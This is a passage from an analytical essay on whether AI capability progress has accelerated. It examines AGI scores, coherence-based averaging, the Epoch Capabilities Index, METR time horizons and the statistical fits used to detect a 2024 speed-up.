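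Thresholds can also hide recent progress. Both models got zero for visual reasoning, so the AGI score doesn't reflect the improvement that Khoja and Hiscott report on part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning. GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%.

At the top end, the score does not count improvement beyond the level of a highly proficient adult. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so the gains that later models made on the hardest FrontierMath problems would add nothing. This cap is reasonable for a measure of distance from human ability, but it makes the score a poor measure of the pace of progress in mathematics, where models have perhaps improved most.

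Even without a floor or a ceiling, two scores give only one rate of progress. We need at least three to see a change of rate, and more than three to tell a lasting change of slope from a single jump. The two scores do show that GPT-5 can do many things that GPT-4 could not, and that the improvement was very uneven.

The scores don't establish a trend for forecasting either. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Reaching 95% by the end of 2028 would take about 11 points a year from GPT-5's release, slightly less than the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The forecast doesn't require progress to accelerate, but it does require progress in memory storage, where scores have not improved. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but think memory storage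 will take a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models.

### Penalising uneven profiles

A score that sums ten domains lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the same domain scores. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. If s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, written as fractions of the maximum, then:

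M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which lies close to the weakest scores when some are very low. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Fourati doesn't choose a single value but averages over the whole range from −1 to 1:

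coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati replaces every score of zero with one millionth, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero and leave the harmonic mean undefined.

GPT-5's reasoning score depends heavily on the type of average used. GPT-5 scored 100% on deduction (weight 0.2), 50% on induction (0.4), 100% on theory of mind (0.2), 100% on planning (0.1) and 0% on adaptation (0.1). The ordinary weighted average is 20 + 20 + 20 + 10 + 0 = 70%. In the weighted geometric mean, the three perfect scores multiply the result by 1 and 0.000001 replaces the zero, so the score is 0.5^0.4 × 0.000001^0.1 = 0.76 × 0.25, or 19%. If all five parts count equally, the geometric mean is only 5.5%. Most of the drop comes from the zero on adaptation, which is worth a single point of the AGI score.

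Fourati's main results keep the ordinary average within each domain and apply the new method only across the ten domains.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, but the published total is 57%. When we recalculate from the published domain scores, GPT-4 still scores 7% and GPT-5 scores about 23%.

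These figures depend heavily on the number that replaces zero. If we use 1% instead of one millionth, GPT-4's score rises to about 12% and GPT-5's to about 36%. Memory storage is GPT-5's only zero, so a model that scored 1% on it and matched GPT-5 everywhere else would also get about 36%, although its ordinary AGI score would be only 0.1 points higher than GPT-5's. Fourati considers a model that scores 30% on memory storage and finds a disproportionate improvement. By our calculation, the coherence score would reach about 54%, while the ordinary score would rise only from 57% to 60%.

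This measure is likely to jump when a model first scores above zero in the last domain where it had scored zero. It also exaggerates the speed-up between GPT generations. Fourati's figures rise by about 7 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by at most 2.5 points a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Progress therefore sped up by a factor of at least 2.8, compared with at least 1.3 under the less strict average. The models and their domain scores are the same in both calculations, and the minimum is higher because the stricter average brings GPT-4's overall score closer to zero.

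Fourati argues that the coherence score is nonetheless more realistic because it is closer to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a broader set of reasoning tasks. This is weak support because the percentages come from unrelated scales, and an easier benchmark would have matched the ordinary average instead. The case for the coherence score rests instead on the idea that a mind with a missing part isn't general, which concerns the level a model has reached, not how fast models are improving.

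### Weights, human theory and human markers

Fourati changes how the domains combine but keeps their equal weights, which can also be challenged. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the AGI score counts them as two. Merging them and averaging over nine domains gives GPT-4 28% and GPT-5 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a much larger change. It also draws on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but it gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, while the AGI score leaves out movement and touch. A model with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would get 50% on the LAPITHS measure.

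Hendrycks and colleagues reply that equal weights favour breadth, but agree that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten domain scores alongside it. This is good advice, but it means giving up the single number that people want to plot over time. The pace of progress then depends on the domain. GPT-5 gained 70% of the available points in reasoning and none in memory storage.

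A deeper objection is that the theory describes differences between people. Psychologists group abilities together because the same people tend to be good at them, and machines may not follow the same pattern. It is rare for a person to solve competition mathematics but remember nothing from the day before, yet that is roughly GPT-5's profile. The pattern may also change between generations of models. Krakauer found that a single general factor explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is at most weak evidence of a change.

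Hendrycks and colleagues defend using a theory of human intelligence because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They ask whether AI has the abilities that people have, which makes sense even if those abilities fit together differently in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory also has the advantage of fixing the domains in advance, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing a model fail it. But the paper also notes that the later decisions about tests and weights, unlike the theory, are not independent of AI. The long record of research on human intelligence supports the list of domains much better than it supports the claim that GPT-5 is at 57%.

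Marking also requires judgement, so two people could score the same model differently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, but they think the task descriptions are clear enough for anyone to apply and that readers can decide whether a marker's judgements are reasonable. They also argue that fixed datasets usually cover only part of the ability they are meant to measure, so a list of tasks should stay useful for longer.

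This flexibility makes comparisons over time harder. If one team scores GPT-5 with the best tests of 2025 and another scores a 2028 model with the best tests of 2028, part of the difference between the scores will come from the tests and the scorers. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 largely avoids this problem because the same researchers published both scores together. Adding later models to the series would mean scoring the old ones again.

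### Scores for other generations

Nobody appears to have published scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 or any model after GPT-5 on the tasks used to score GPT-4 and GPT-5. The project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only those two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original scores in November. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast, but he gave no new score.

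Google DeepMind has proposed a more rigorous version of the idea. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that earlier efforts, including the AGI score, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They list ten faculties, among them attention, learning and social cognition. They would give the same private tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats, so scores would depend on measured human performance rather than a marker's judgement of what an educated adult can do. So far, they have shown profiles of only three hypothetical systems. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a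 public contest to create better ones.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) covers several generations of models. Its researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, each on a scale from 0 to 5+. A model's ability on each kind of demand is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, from Meta, this was 4.3 for natural science, and the model answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The estimate uses only that model's own answers, so unlike an ECI score, it doesn't change when someone adds another model.

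Davinci-002, which has as many parameters as GPT-3, answered 15.7% of all the questions correctly, compared with 41.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 71.3% for GPT-4o and 84.3% for o1. The profiles of separate abilities are more informative than these totals. Reasoning models clearly improved on logical and quantitative tasks and on picking out relevant information, while knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. But the comparison stops at o1 and, like the AGI score, has floor and ceiling effects, because it includes too few very easy questions to measure the oldest models well and too few very hard ones for the newest.

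*GIM* (2026) uses item response theory to estimate ability in seven cognitive categories. It finds that models with similar overall scores can differ noticeably across those categories, which is another reason to interpret overall scores cautiously.

Only Krakauer draws a conclusion about acceleration from general intelligence scores. He places 19 models on a scale of general ability based on five benchmarks, with the weakest model at 0 and the strongest at 100. GPT-4 scores 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview, the first public version of o1, 100. Krakauer sees growth speeding up around mid-2024. This fits the scores, which rose by about 24 points a year between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and 42 a year between those of GPT-4o and o1-preview. But the faster rate comes from a single gain of 14 points over four months, which could equally be a one-time jump from the arrival of reasoning models.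 DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released four months later, also scores 100. Three of the five benchmarks were nearly saturated by then, which left little room to measure anything better.

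## Was the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 larger than earlier steps?

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4 on the AGI score, but GPT-3 has no AGI score, so we can't compare this gain with the previous one. The capability scale behind the ECI and the time horizon from Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) both cover all three models. On the capability scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On time horizons, the step to GPT-4 was slightly larger in METR's original figures, but the step to GPT-5 is larger in the revised ones. Whether progress per year was also faster depends on how we date GPT-3.

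In an appendix, Ho and colleagues repeated their calculation with older models included. Epoch AI also extended the ECI back to December 2021. For time horizons, the table below gives METR's original figures and those from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks. Steps in time horizon are shown as ratios because time horizons have grown exponentially.

| Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
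|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability units | – | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | +0.61 | +0.99 |
| Extended ECI | – | 104.6 | 125.8 | 150 | +21.2 | +24.2 |
| Time horizon, original (minutes) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 5.4 | 137 | ×36 | ×25 |
| Time horizon, revised (minutes) | – | – | 3.5 | 214 | – | ×61 |

In capability units, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.6 times as large as the step to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues write that it was possibly twice as large, which is a little more than their numbers support. On the extended ECI, the step to GPT-5 was only 1.14 times as large.

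### Which GPT-3, and when?

The GPT-3 model that Ho and colleagues scored was text-davinci-001, a version OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. It dates from January 2022, 20 months after the original GPT-3, so we can calculate the yearly rate starting from either date.

| Gain per year | GPT-3 to GPT-4, from May 2020 | GPT-3 to GPT-4, from January 2022 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
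| Capability units | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Extended ECI points | 7.6 | 18.9 | 10.1 |

Whether progress sped up after GPT-4 depends on which date we use for GPT-3. In capability units, progress was almost twice as fast after GPT-4 as before it if we date GPT-3 to May 2020, but about a quarter slower if we date it to January 2022. The ECI also shows a speedup with the earlier date and a slowdown with the later one. The rates before and after GPT-4 would be equal if we dated GPT-3 to September 2021 in capability units, or to February 2021 on the ECI.

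Both starting dates have a flaw. Starting in May 2020 credits the original GPT-3 with training that OpenAI did later, so the starting score is too high and the rise to GPT-4 looks too slow. Starting in January 2022 matches the score to the date, but it leaves out 20 of the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It also starts from a model that was no longer the best available. In Epoch AI's extended table, Google's GLaM had already reached 109.0 in December 2021, about 4 points above the instruction-trained GPT-3. Part of the fast rise from January 2022 to GPT-4 was therefore OpenAI catching up with Google.

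The best comparison would start in May 2020 with a score for the original GPT-3, but nobody seems to have published one. To match the later pace of 0.41 units a year, scores would need to rise 1.15 units in the 2.8 years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which would put the original GPT-3 at 0.47. The extra training that turned it into text-davinci-001 would then have added 0.54 units, nearly as much as the whole step from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4. That seems like a lot, but we can't rule it out.

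Time horizons allow a rough estimate of GPT-3's missing score. Ho and colleagues found that a model with capability C has a time horizon of about exp(3.69 × C − 4.58) minutes. METR's figure of 0.15 minutes for GPT-3 would correspond to a capability of 0.73. The rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then be 0.32 units a year, and progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30% faster. This is only a guess, since the formula is based on models released in 2023 or later and METR's tasks are mostly about software.

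METR did not test the original GPT-3 either. It tested davinci-002, a version that OpenAI released in August 2023, but Epoch AI's table dates it to May 2020, when the original came out. If we dated every model by when the tested version came out, the GPT-3 that METR tested would come five months after GPT-4.

### How good are the early scores?

The two capability scales give nearly the same size for GPT-5's step but different sizes for GPT-4's. At roughly 24 ECI points per unit, GPT-5's step of 0.99 units is about 24 points, the same as in Epoch AI's extended table. GPT-4's step of 0.61 units is only about 15 points, compared with 21 in the table. The difference comes almost entirely from GPT-3, whose capability of 1.01 converts to an ECI of about 112, while Epoch AI's estimate is 104.6.

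Epoch AI's interval for that estimate runs from about 80 to 112, so the converted score is at its upper end. The interval is too wide to determine whether the step to GPT-4 or the step to GPT-5 was larger. If GPT-3's score is 112, the step to GPT-4 was 14 points, and the step to GPT-5 was 1.7 times as large. If GPT-3's score is 80, the step to GPT-4 was 46 points, nearly twice the size of the step to GPT-5.

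The interval is wide because there is little early data. Including the years before 2023 added only about 100 benchmark scores to Ho and colleagues' analysis. For its extended table, Epoch AI had to accept some early models with only three benchmark scores instead of the usual four.

GPT-4's score matters even more than GPT-3's because it is the end of one step and the start of the next. Raising it by one point makes the earlier step a point larger and the later step a point smaller. On the extended ECI, the two steps would be equal if GPT-4 scored 127.3 instead of 125.8. The interval for its score runs from 115 to 133, so a correction of 1.5 points would not be unusual. For the steps to be equal in capability units, GPT-4's score would have to change by 0.19, or about 4 to 5 ECI points, which is still well within that interval.

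### Why GPT-2 has no usable ECI score

The standard ECI leaves out models released before 2023. Epoch AI extended it to earlier models but had only two data points from 2019 and 2020, so it started the analysis in December 2021 to avoid a long gap. Ho and colleagues' appendix includes some data from 2019, but its table of GPT models starts with text-davinci-001.

More test results for GPT-2 would help only if the tests were easy enough. Scores near the bottom of a benchmark measure capability as imprecisely as scores near the top. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 2% is rated 0.7 units above one that scores 1%. That difference is larger than the whole step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and a few lucky answers could produce it. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem with scores just above random guessing.

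Epoch AI's extended table shows this effect in a small model. Meta's OPT-1.3B has 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2. Its estimated ECI is 50, with an interval from 10 to 119. The top of that interval is about level with GPT-3.5, and the bottom is further below GPT-3 than GPT-3 is below GPT-5. A GPT-2 score with an interval that wide would be useless for judging the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

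### Time horizons

METR has a figure for GPT-2 because some of its tasks take a person only a few seconds. GPT-2's time horizon was 0.04 minutes, or about 2.4 seconds, and GPT-3's was 9 seconds, a little under two doublings. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released the full model only in November. The doubling time is about 8 months counting from the announcement, or 3.5 months from the full release. The interval for GPT-2's time horizon runs from roughly zero to 0.13 minutes, so neither doubling time is very reliable.

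The later steps are easier to compare. The original time horizon rose 36-fold (5.2 doublings) in the 33.5 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 25-fold (4.7 doublings) in the 28.8 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The step to GPT-4 was larger but also took longer, so the pace was nearly the same, at 6.5 months per doubling before GPT-4 and 6.2 after it. Epoch AI made the same comparison and concluded that both gains fit the long-term trend.

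METR's revision ended this near-tie. With the new tasks, GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The step between them grew from 25-fold to 61-fold, and the larger figure corresponds to one doubling every 4.9 months.

METR did not rerun GPT-2 or GPT-3 because that would have required major changes to the software through which models use tools. If we keep GPT-3's old figure, the step to GPT-4 shrinks to 23-fold, with a doubling every 7.4 months. If GPT-3's figure would have fallen by 35%, as GPT-4's did, the step stays at 36-fold, with a doubling every 6.5 months. The pace after GPT-4 is clearly faster in both cases.

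A later correction has little effect on this result. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a curve-fitting mistake. The fix lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. Even with the full 20% taken off GPT-5 and nothing off GPT-4, the later pace is 5.1 months per doubling. The August copy of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still uses version 1.1, which includes this correction.

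The choice of tasks is a bigger worry. METR thinks the new collection probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised figures may measure a slightly different trend. The collection has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, or somewhat less when comparing models with each other. GPT-4 ends one step and starts the next, so an error in its score shifts the two doubling times in opposite directions. If its time horizon were 6.9 minutes, the top of its revised interval, and GPT-3's old figure were kept, the doubling times would be 6.1 months before GPT-4 and 5.8 months after it, nearly equal again. The revised figures suggest a faster pace after GPT-4, but an error in GPT-4's score alone could account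 for most of the difference.

### Why GPT-5 felt like a smaller step

Many people thought GPT-5 was a smaller step than GPT-4. Before the launch, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* relayed a report that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. On launch day, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quoted an AI researcher who called the model a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting". Wildeford's *GPT-5* described the model as an incremental step on benchmarks and said it left experts unexcited, but argued that only people with unrealistic expectations should be disappointed.

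Some of the evidence for a small step came from saturated benchmarks. The journalist Alex Wilkins wrote in *New Scientist* that GPT-5's gains on many benchmarks were smaller than GPT-4's. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, Wilkins cited MMLU and HumanEval when asked for examples. GPT-5 gained only a few points on MMLU. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. GPT-5 could have gained at most 33 points there, and it cut the share of failures by a factor of five.

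Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by using different well-known tests for each step, drawn from the period and particularly from those on which the older model had struggled. It found large gains for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. This choice of tests matches how people at the time would have noticed progress. But the older model's low scores leave plenty of room for a large gain, so this method can't show which step was larger.

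Ho and colleagues offer a better explanation for the disappointment. OpenAI released many more notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so people had already seen most of the improvement. Their appendix gives GPT-4o a capability of 1.76, o1 2.26, o3 2.48 and GPT-5 2.61. GPT-5 was therefore only 0.13 units above o3, which had come out less than four months earlier, and about 87% of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was already available in o3.

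People who had been using OpenAI's best model got a smaller upgrade when GPT-5 launched than when GPT-4 did. On the extended ECI, GPT-4 scored 7.2 points higher than GPT-3.5, while GPT-5 scored only 3.2 points higher than o3. The contrast is sharper on METR's original measurements, where GPT-4's time horizon was about 9 times as long as that of a version of GPT-3.5, and GPT-5's was 1.5 times as long as o3's. METR's revised measurements raise that last figure to 1.8. However, the gain over o3 was only the last part of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

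GPT-5 scored 0.13 units higher than o3, which was released 113 days earlier. That is a rate of 0.42 units a year, almost exactly the average from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The difference between o3 and GPT-5 is small enough that the match may be partly luck, but it doesn't suggest a slowdown.

The improvement people noticed also depended on which models they used. Someone who went from GPT-4o to GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting would have gained 0.85 units. Someone who had used o3 and whose questions now went to GPT-5's fast model might have gained little or nothing. Ho and colleagues note that people's impressions of a model may also depend on its speed and price, which their scores don't include.

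GPT-4 had also set an unusually high standard. According to The Decoder, it led the ECI for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and each lead lasted a median of about seven weeks. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 was about 3 points above the trend line for record-setting models without reasoning training. GPT-5 was almost exactly on the faster-rising line for reasoning models, so its score was less surprising than GPT-4's.

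### What is a product name worth?

OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to an earlier model. Wildeford reports a rumour that it considered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 for the name at different times. We can use Ho and colleagues' scores to see how big the step from GPT-4 would have been in each case.

| If this model had been GPT-5 | Release | Gain over GPT-4 | Compared with GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Gain per year |
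|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.64 | 1.0 times | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.46 | 0.8 times | 0.23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.86 | 1.4 times | 0.41 |
| The actual GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.99 | 1.6 times | 0.41 |

If OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to o1, the steps to GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have been almost the same size. If it had given the name to GPT-4.5, people could have said that progress was slowing, even though o1 was already available and scored higher. The models and their abilities are the same in every row, and the only difference is which model is called GPT-5. The yearly gain also depends on that choice, but it is the same for o3 and GPT-5 because GPT-5's larger gain took proportionally longer.

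A single name can also cover models of very different ability. In Epoch AI's September data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126.2 and the June version scored 121.9, so the step to GPT-5 was either 24 or 28 points, depending on which version we use. The spread is wider in newer families. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6, a gap three quarters as large as the step from the March GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 6 points lower than GPT-5, which came out nine months earlier.

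Names are still useful as shorthand for particular models. Ho and colleagues suggest using the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a yardstick, since many researchers know both models well. By this measure, o1-mini was about half a jump above GPT-4. The yardstick is based on the scores of two specific models, so it works even if the step to the next version number is not as large.

Counting by generation and counting by year give opposite results for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI gave it an ECI score of 166 in September, 16 points above GPT-5. That gain is about two thirds of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so progress per generation slowed. But GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5, so the ECI rose by about 15 points a year, compared with 10 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On its own index, Artificial Analysis found a gain of only 6 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out two months before GPT-6 Astra.

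## Has the best available model improved faster since 2024?

Comparing GPT generations relies on a few models from one company, whereas the frontier includes the record-setting models from every company. Three analyses have measured how fast the frontier rises: one by Ho and colleagues in November 2025, one by Epoch AI a month later, and another by Epoch AI, using a different design, in September 2026. In all three, the faster rate is roughly double the slower one.

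| Published | Shape fitted to the records | Slower rate (ECI points a year) | Faster rate (ECI points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | One line with a bend in April 2024 | about 8 | about 16 | 1.95 |
| December 2025 | One line with a bend on 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| September 2026 | Separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |

We converted the November rates from capability units. The September rates come from the weekly trend values that Epoch AI published alongside its rounded figures of 6 and 14.

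The three analyses use different methods, but all of them start from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores and cover many of the same models. A flaw in those scores would affect all three, so they are not independent confirmations.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. By that ratio, a gain of 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every 7 months, and 15.5 points a year to a doubling about every 4 months.

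### One line with a bend

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to their frontier models, and it rises by 0.55 capability units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They then allowed one change in slope at whichever date fit the data best. The best fit put the change in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

That 1.95-fold increase falls just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues used for detecting an acceleration. The shortfall matters little, since the exact threshold has no special significance. A better reason for caution is that they call their method fairly ad hoc, and it often detected accelerations in simulated data that contained none. They also found that a simple forecast extending the existing trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Every model that set a record that year was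 a reasoning model.

The December analysis has more detail. It covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch AI fitted these 17 scores with a line of this form:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date in years and τ is the date of the bend. The last term is zero before the bend, so the slope is b before it and b + c after it. The two halves have to meet at τ, so the line can't jump there.

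The fitting procedure tested 5,000 dates for τ, excluding the first and last tenth of the period. For each date, it found the a, b and c that minimized the sum of squared errors, then it selected the date with the smallest sum. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The ratio of the slopes is 1.85, an increase of 85%, although Epoch AI's summary gives the acceleration as 90%.

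The published table contains 17 record-setting models, from DeepMind's Gopher at 104.0 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0. Refitting the trend to these models gives the same two slopes. Only six of them came out before the bend, and four of those date from the 14 weeks between December 2021 and March 2022, when scores are least certain.

The other two are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out almost a year apart. The slower rate therefore depends on a few scores, most of them poorly measured, while the faster rate depends on eleven better-measured scores. Epoch AI reports that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

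### Is the bent line really better than a straight one?

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting c to zero makes it straight. So a smaller error is evidence of a bend only if the error shrank by more than we would expect from the extra flexibility alone.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are two standard ways to judge this. Each adds a penalty for every value that the computer can adjust, and a lower total is better:

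AIC = n × ln(S / n) + 2 × k

BIC = n × ln(S / n) + ln(n) × k

S is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of data points and k is the number of adjustable values. A straight line has two adjustable values, its starting level and its slope. The bent line has four, adding a second slope and the date of the bend. With 17 points, ln(n) is 2.83, so BIC penalizes each extra value more than AIC does. The sums of squared errors below come from our refit, and the AIC and BIC values are Epoch AI's.

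| Fit | Adjustable values | Sum of squared errors | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Adding the bend reduces the squared error by about 42%, which lowers the first term of both AIC and BIC by 9.2. The two extra parameters add 4 points to AIC and 5.7 to BIC, so the bent line still has the better score on both.

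Epoch AI converts the differences into odds. On AIC, the evidence ratio is 13.5 to 1 in favour of the bend. On BIC, the Bayes factor is 5.7, so someone who started with even odds on a bend would now give it a probability of about 85%. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence, and it probably overstates the case for a bend a little. Both criteria count the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, but searching through thousands of dates gives the line more freedom to fit the data than that. Epoch AI also compared only these two shapes and did not test smooth exponential growth.

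### How large was the change, and when did it happen?

Epoch AI used bootstrapping to test how much the result depends on particular models. It drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 record-setters and compared the two fits on each sample. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. Epoch AI also resampled the whole dataset, found the new record-setters each time and refitted the bent line, which produced the following 90% ranges.

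| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the bend (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the bend (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The range for the ratio runs from a 30% speed-up to more than a tripling. "Nearly doubled" is a fair central estimate, but we know the size of the speed-up only roughly.

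The date is even less precise. Its range covers 17 months, from three days after GPT-4's release to about three weeks before the release of the first reasoning models.

An oddity in the data is another reason not to rely on the exact day. The December table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. In Epoch AI's September table, the May version scores only 127.2, while a version from 24 September scores 132.7. The December entry therefore seems to combine the later version's score with the earlier version's date.

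Removing that entry makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record-setter in its place. By our calculation, the bend then moves to mid-May and the ratio rises to about 2.0. Putting the bend at the end of February or in late June instead makes the fit only 3 or 4% worse. The speed-up remains after the correction, but we can date its start only to the first half of 2024, not specifically to 8 April.

### Separate lines for two kinds of model

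For its September 2026 update, Epoch AI sorted the models into non-reasoning and reasoning groups instead of searching for a date, then fitted a straight line to the record-setting models in each group. It counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. The data run to 1 September 2026 and, unlike the December data, include nothing from before 2023.

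The line for non-reasoning models includes 10 record-setting models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models includes 13, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year.

Fitting two separate lines compares reasoning and non-reasoning models, whose release dates overlap, whereas fitting a bent line compares an earlier period with a later one. Half of the non-reasoning record-setters came out after o1-mini and were never the best model available, only the best non-reasoning model. The slower, non-reasoning line is therefore partly an estimate of how progress might have continued without reasoning models.

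Separate lines can also show a jump in level. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. That 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the slower, non-reasoning rate. The gap then grew by nearly 8 points a year. Extended to June 2026, the non-reasoning line reaches 143.7, compared with 162.0 for the reasoning line. About a quarter of that 18-point gap comes from the initial jump and the rest from the reasoning line's steeper slope.

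The sudden jump in September may also explain why the bent line turns in the spring, months before any reasoning model existed. A bent line can't jump, so it has to start climbing early to reach the higher level in time. If we extend the two September lines backwards, they meet in early February 2024, seven months before o1-mini.

Progress may have picked up before reasoning models arrived. The frontier barely rose in the year after GPT-4. It then rose by 3.5 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, a rate of about 11 points a year, and neither of those is a reasoning model. This is only a hint, because four months is a short time and each score is uncertain by several points.

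The same pattern makes the slower, non-reasoning line the less reliable of the two. By our calculation, the reasoning line accounts for 98% of the variation in its record-setting models' scores and misses none of them by much more than 2 points. The non-reasoning line accounts for only 79%. GPT-4 is above it, the next few models are below it, and the last few are above it again. Its slope of 6 points a year is an average of a year in which scores barely changed and a year in which they rose by about 11 points.

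The current rate of about 14 points a year is fairly well established, but "more than twice as fast" depends on the earlier rate, which is much less certain. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models, but said it could not determine a precise growth rate. It also noted that developers changed several things about training and use within the same few months, and sorting models into two groups can't separate the effects of those changes.

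### A higher rate that has stayed about the same

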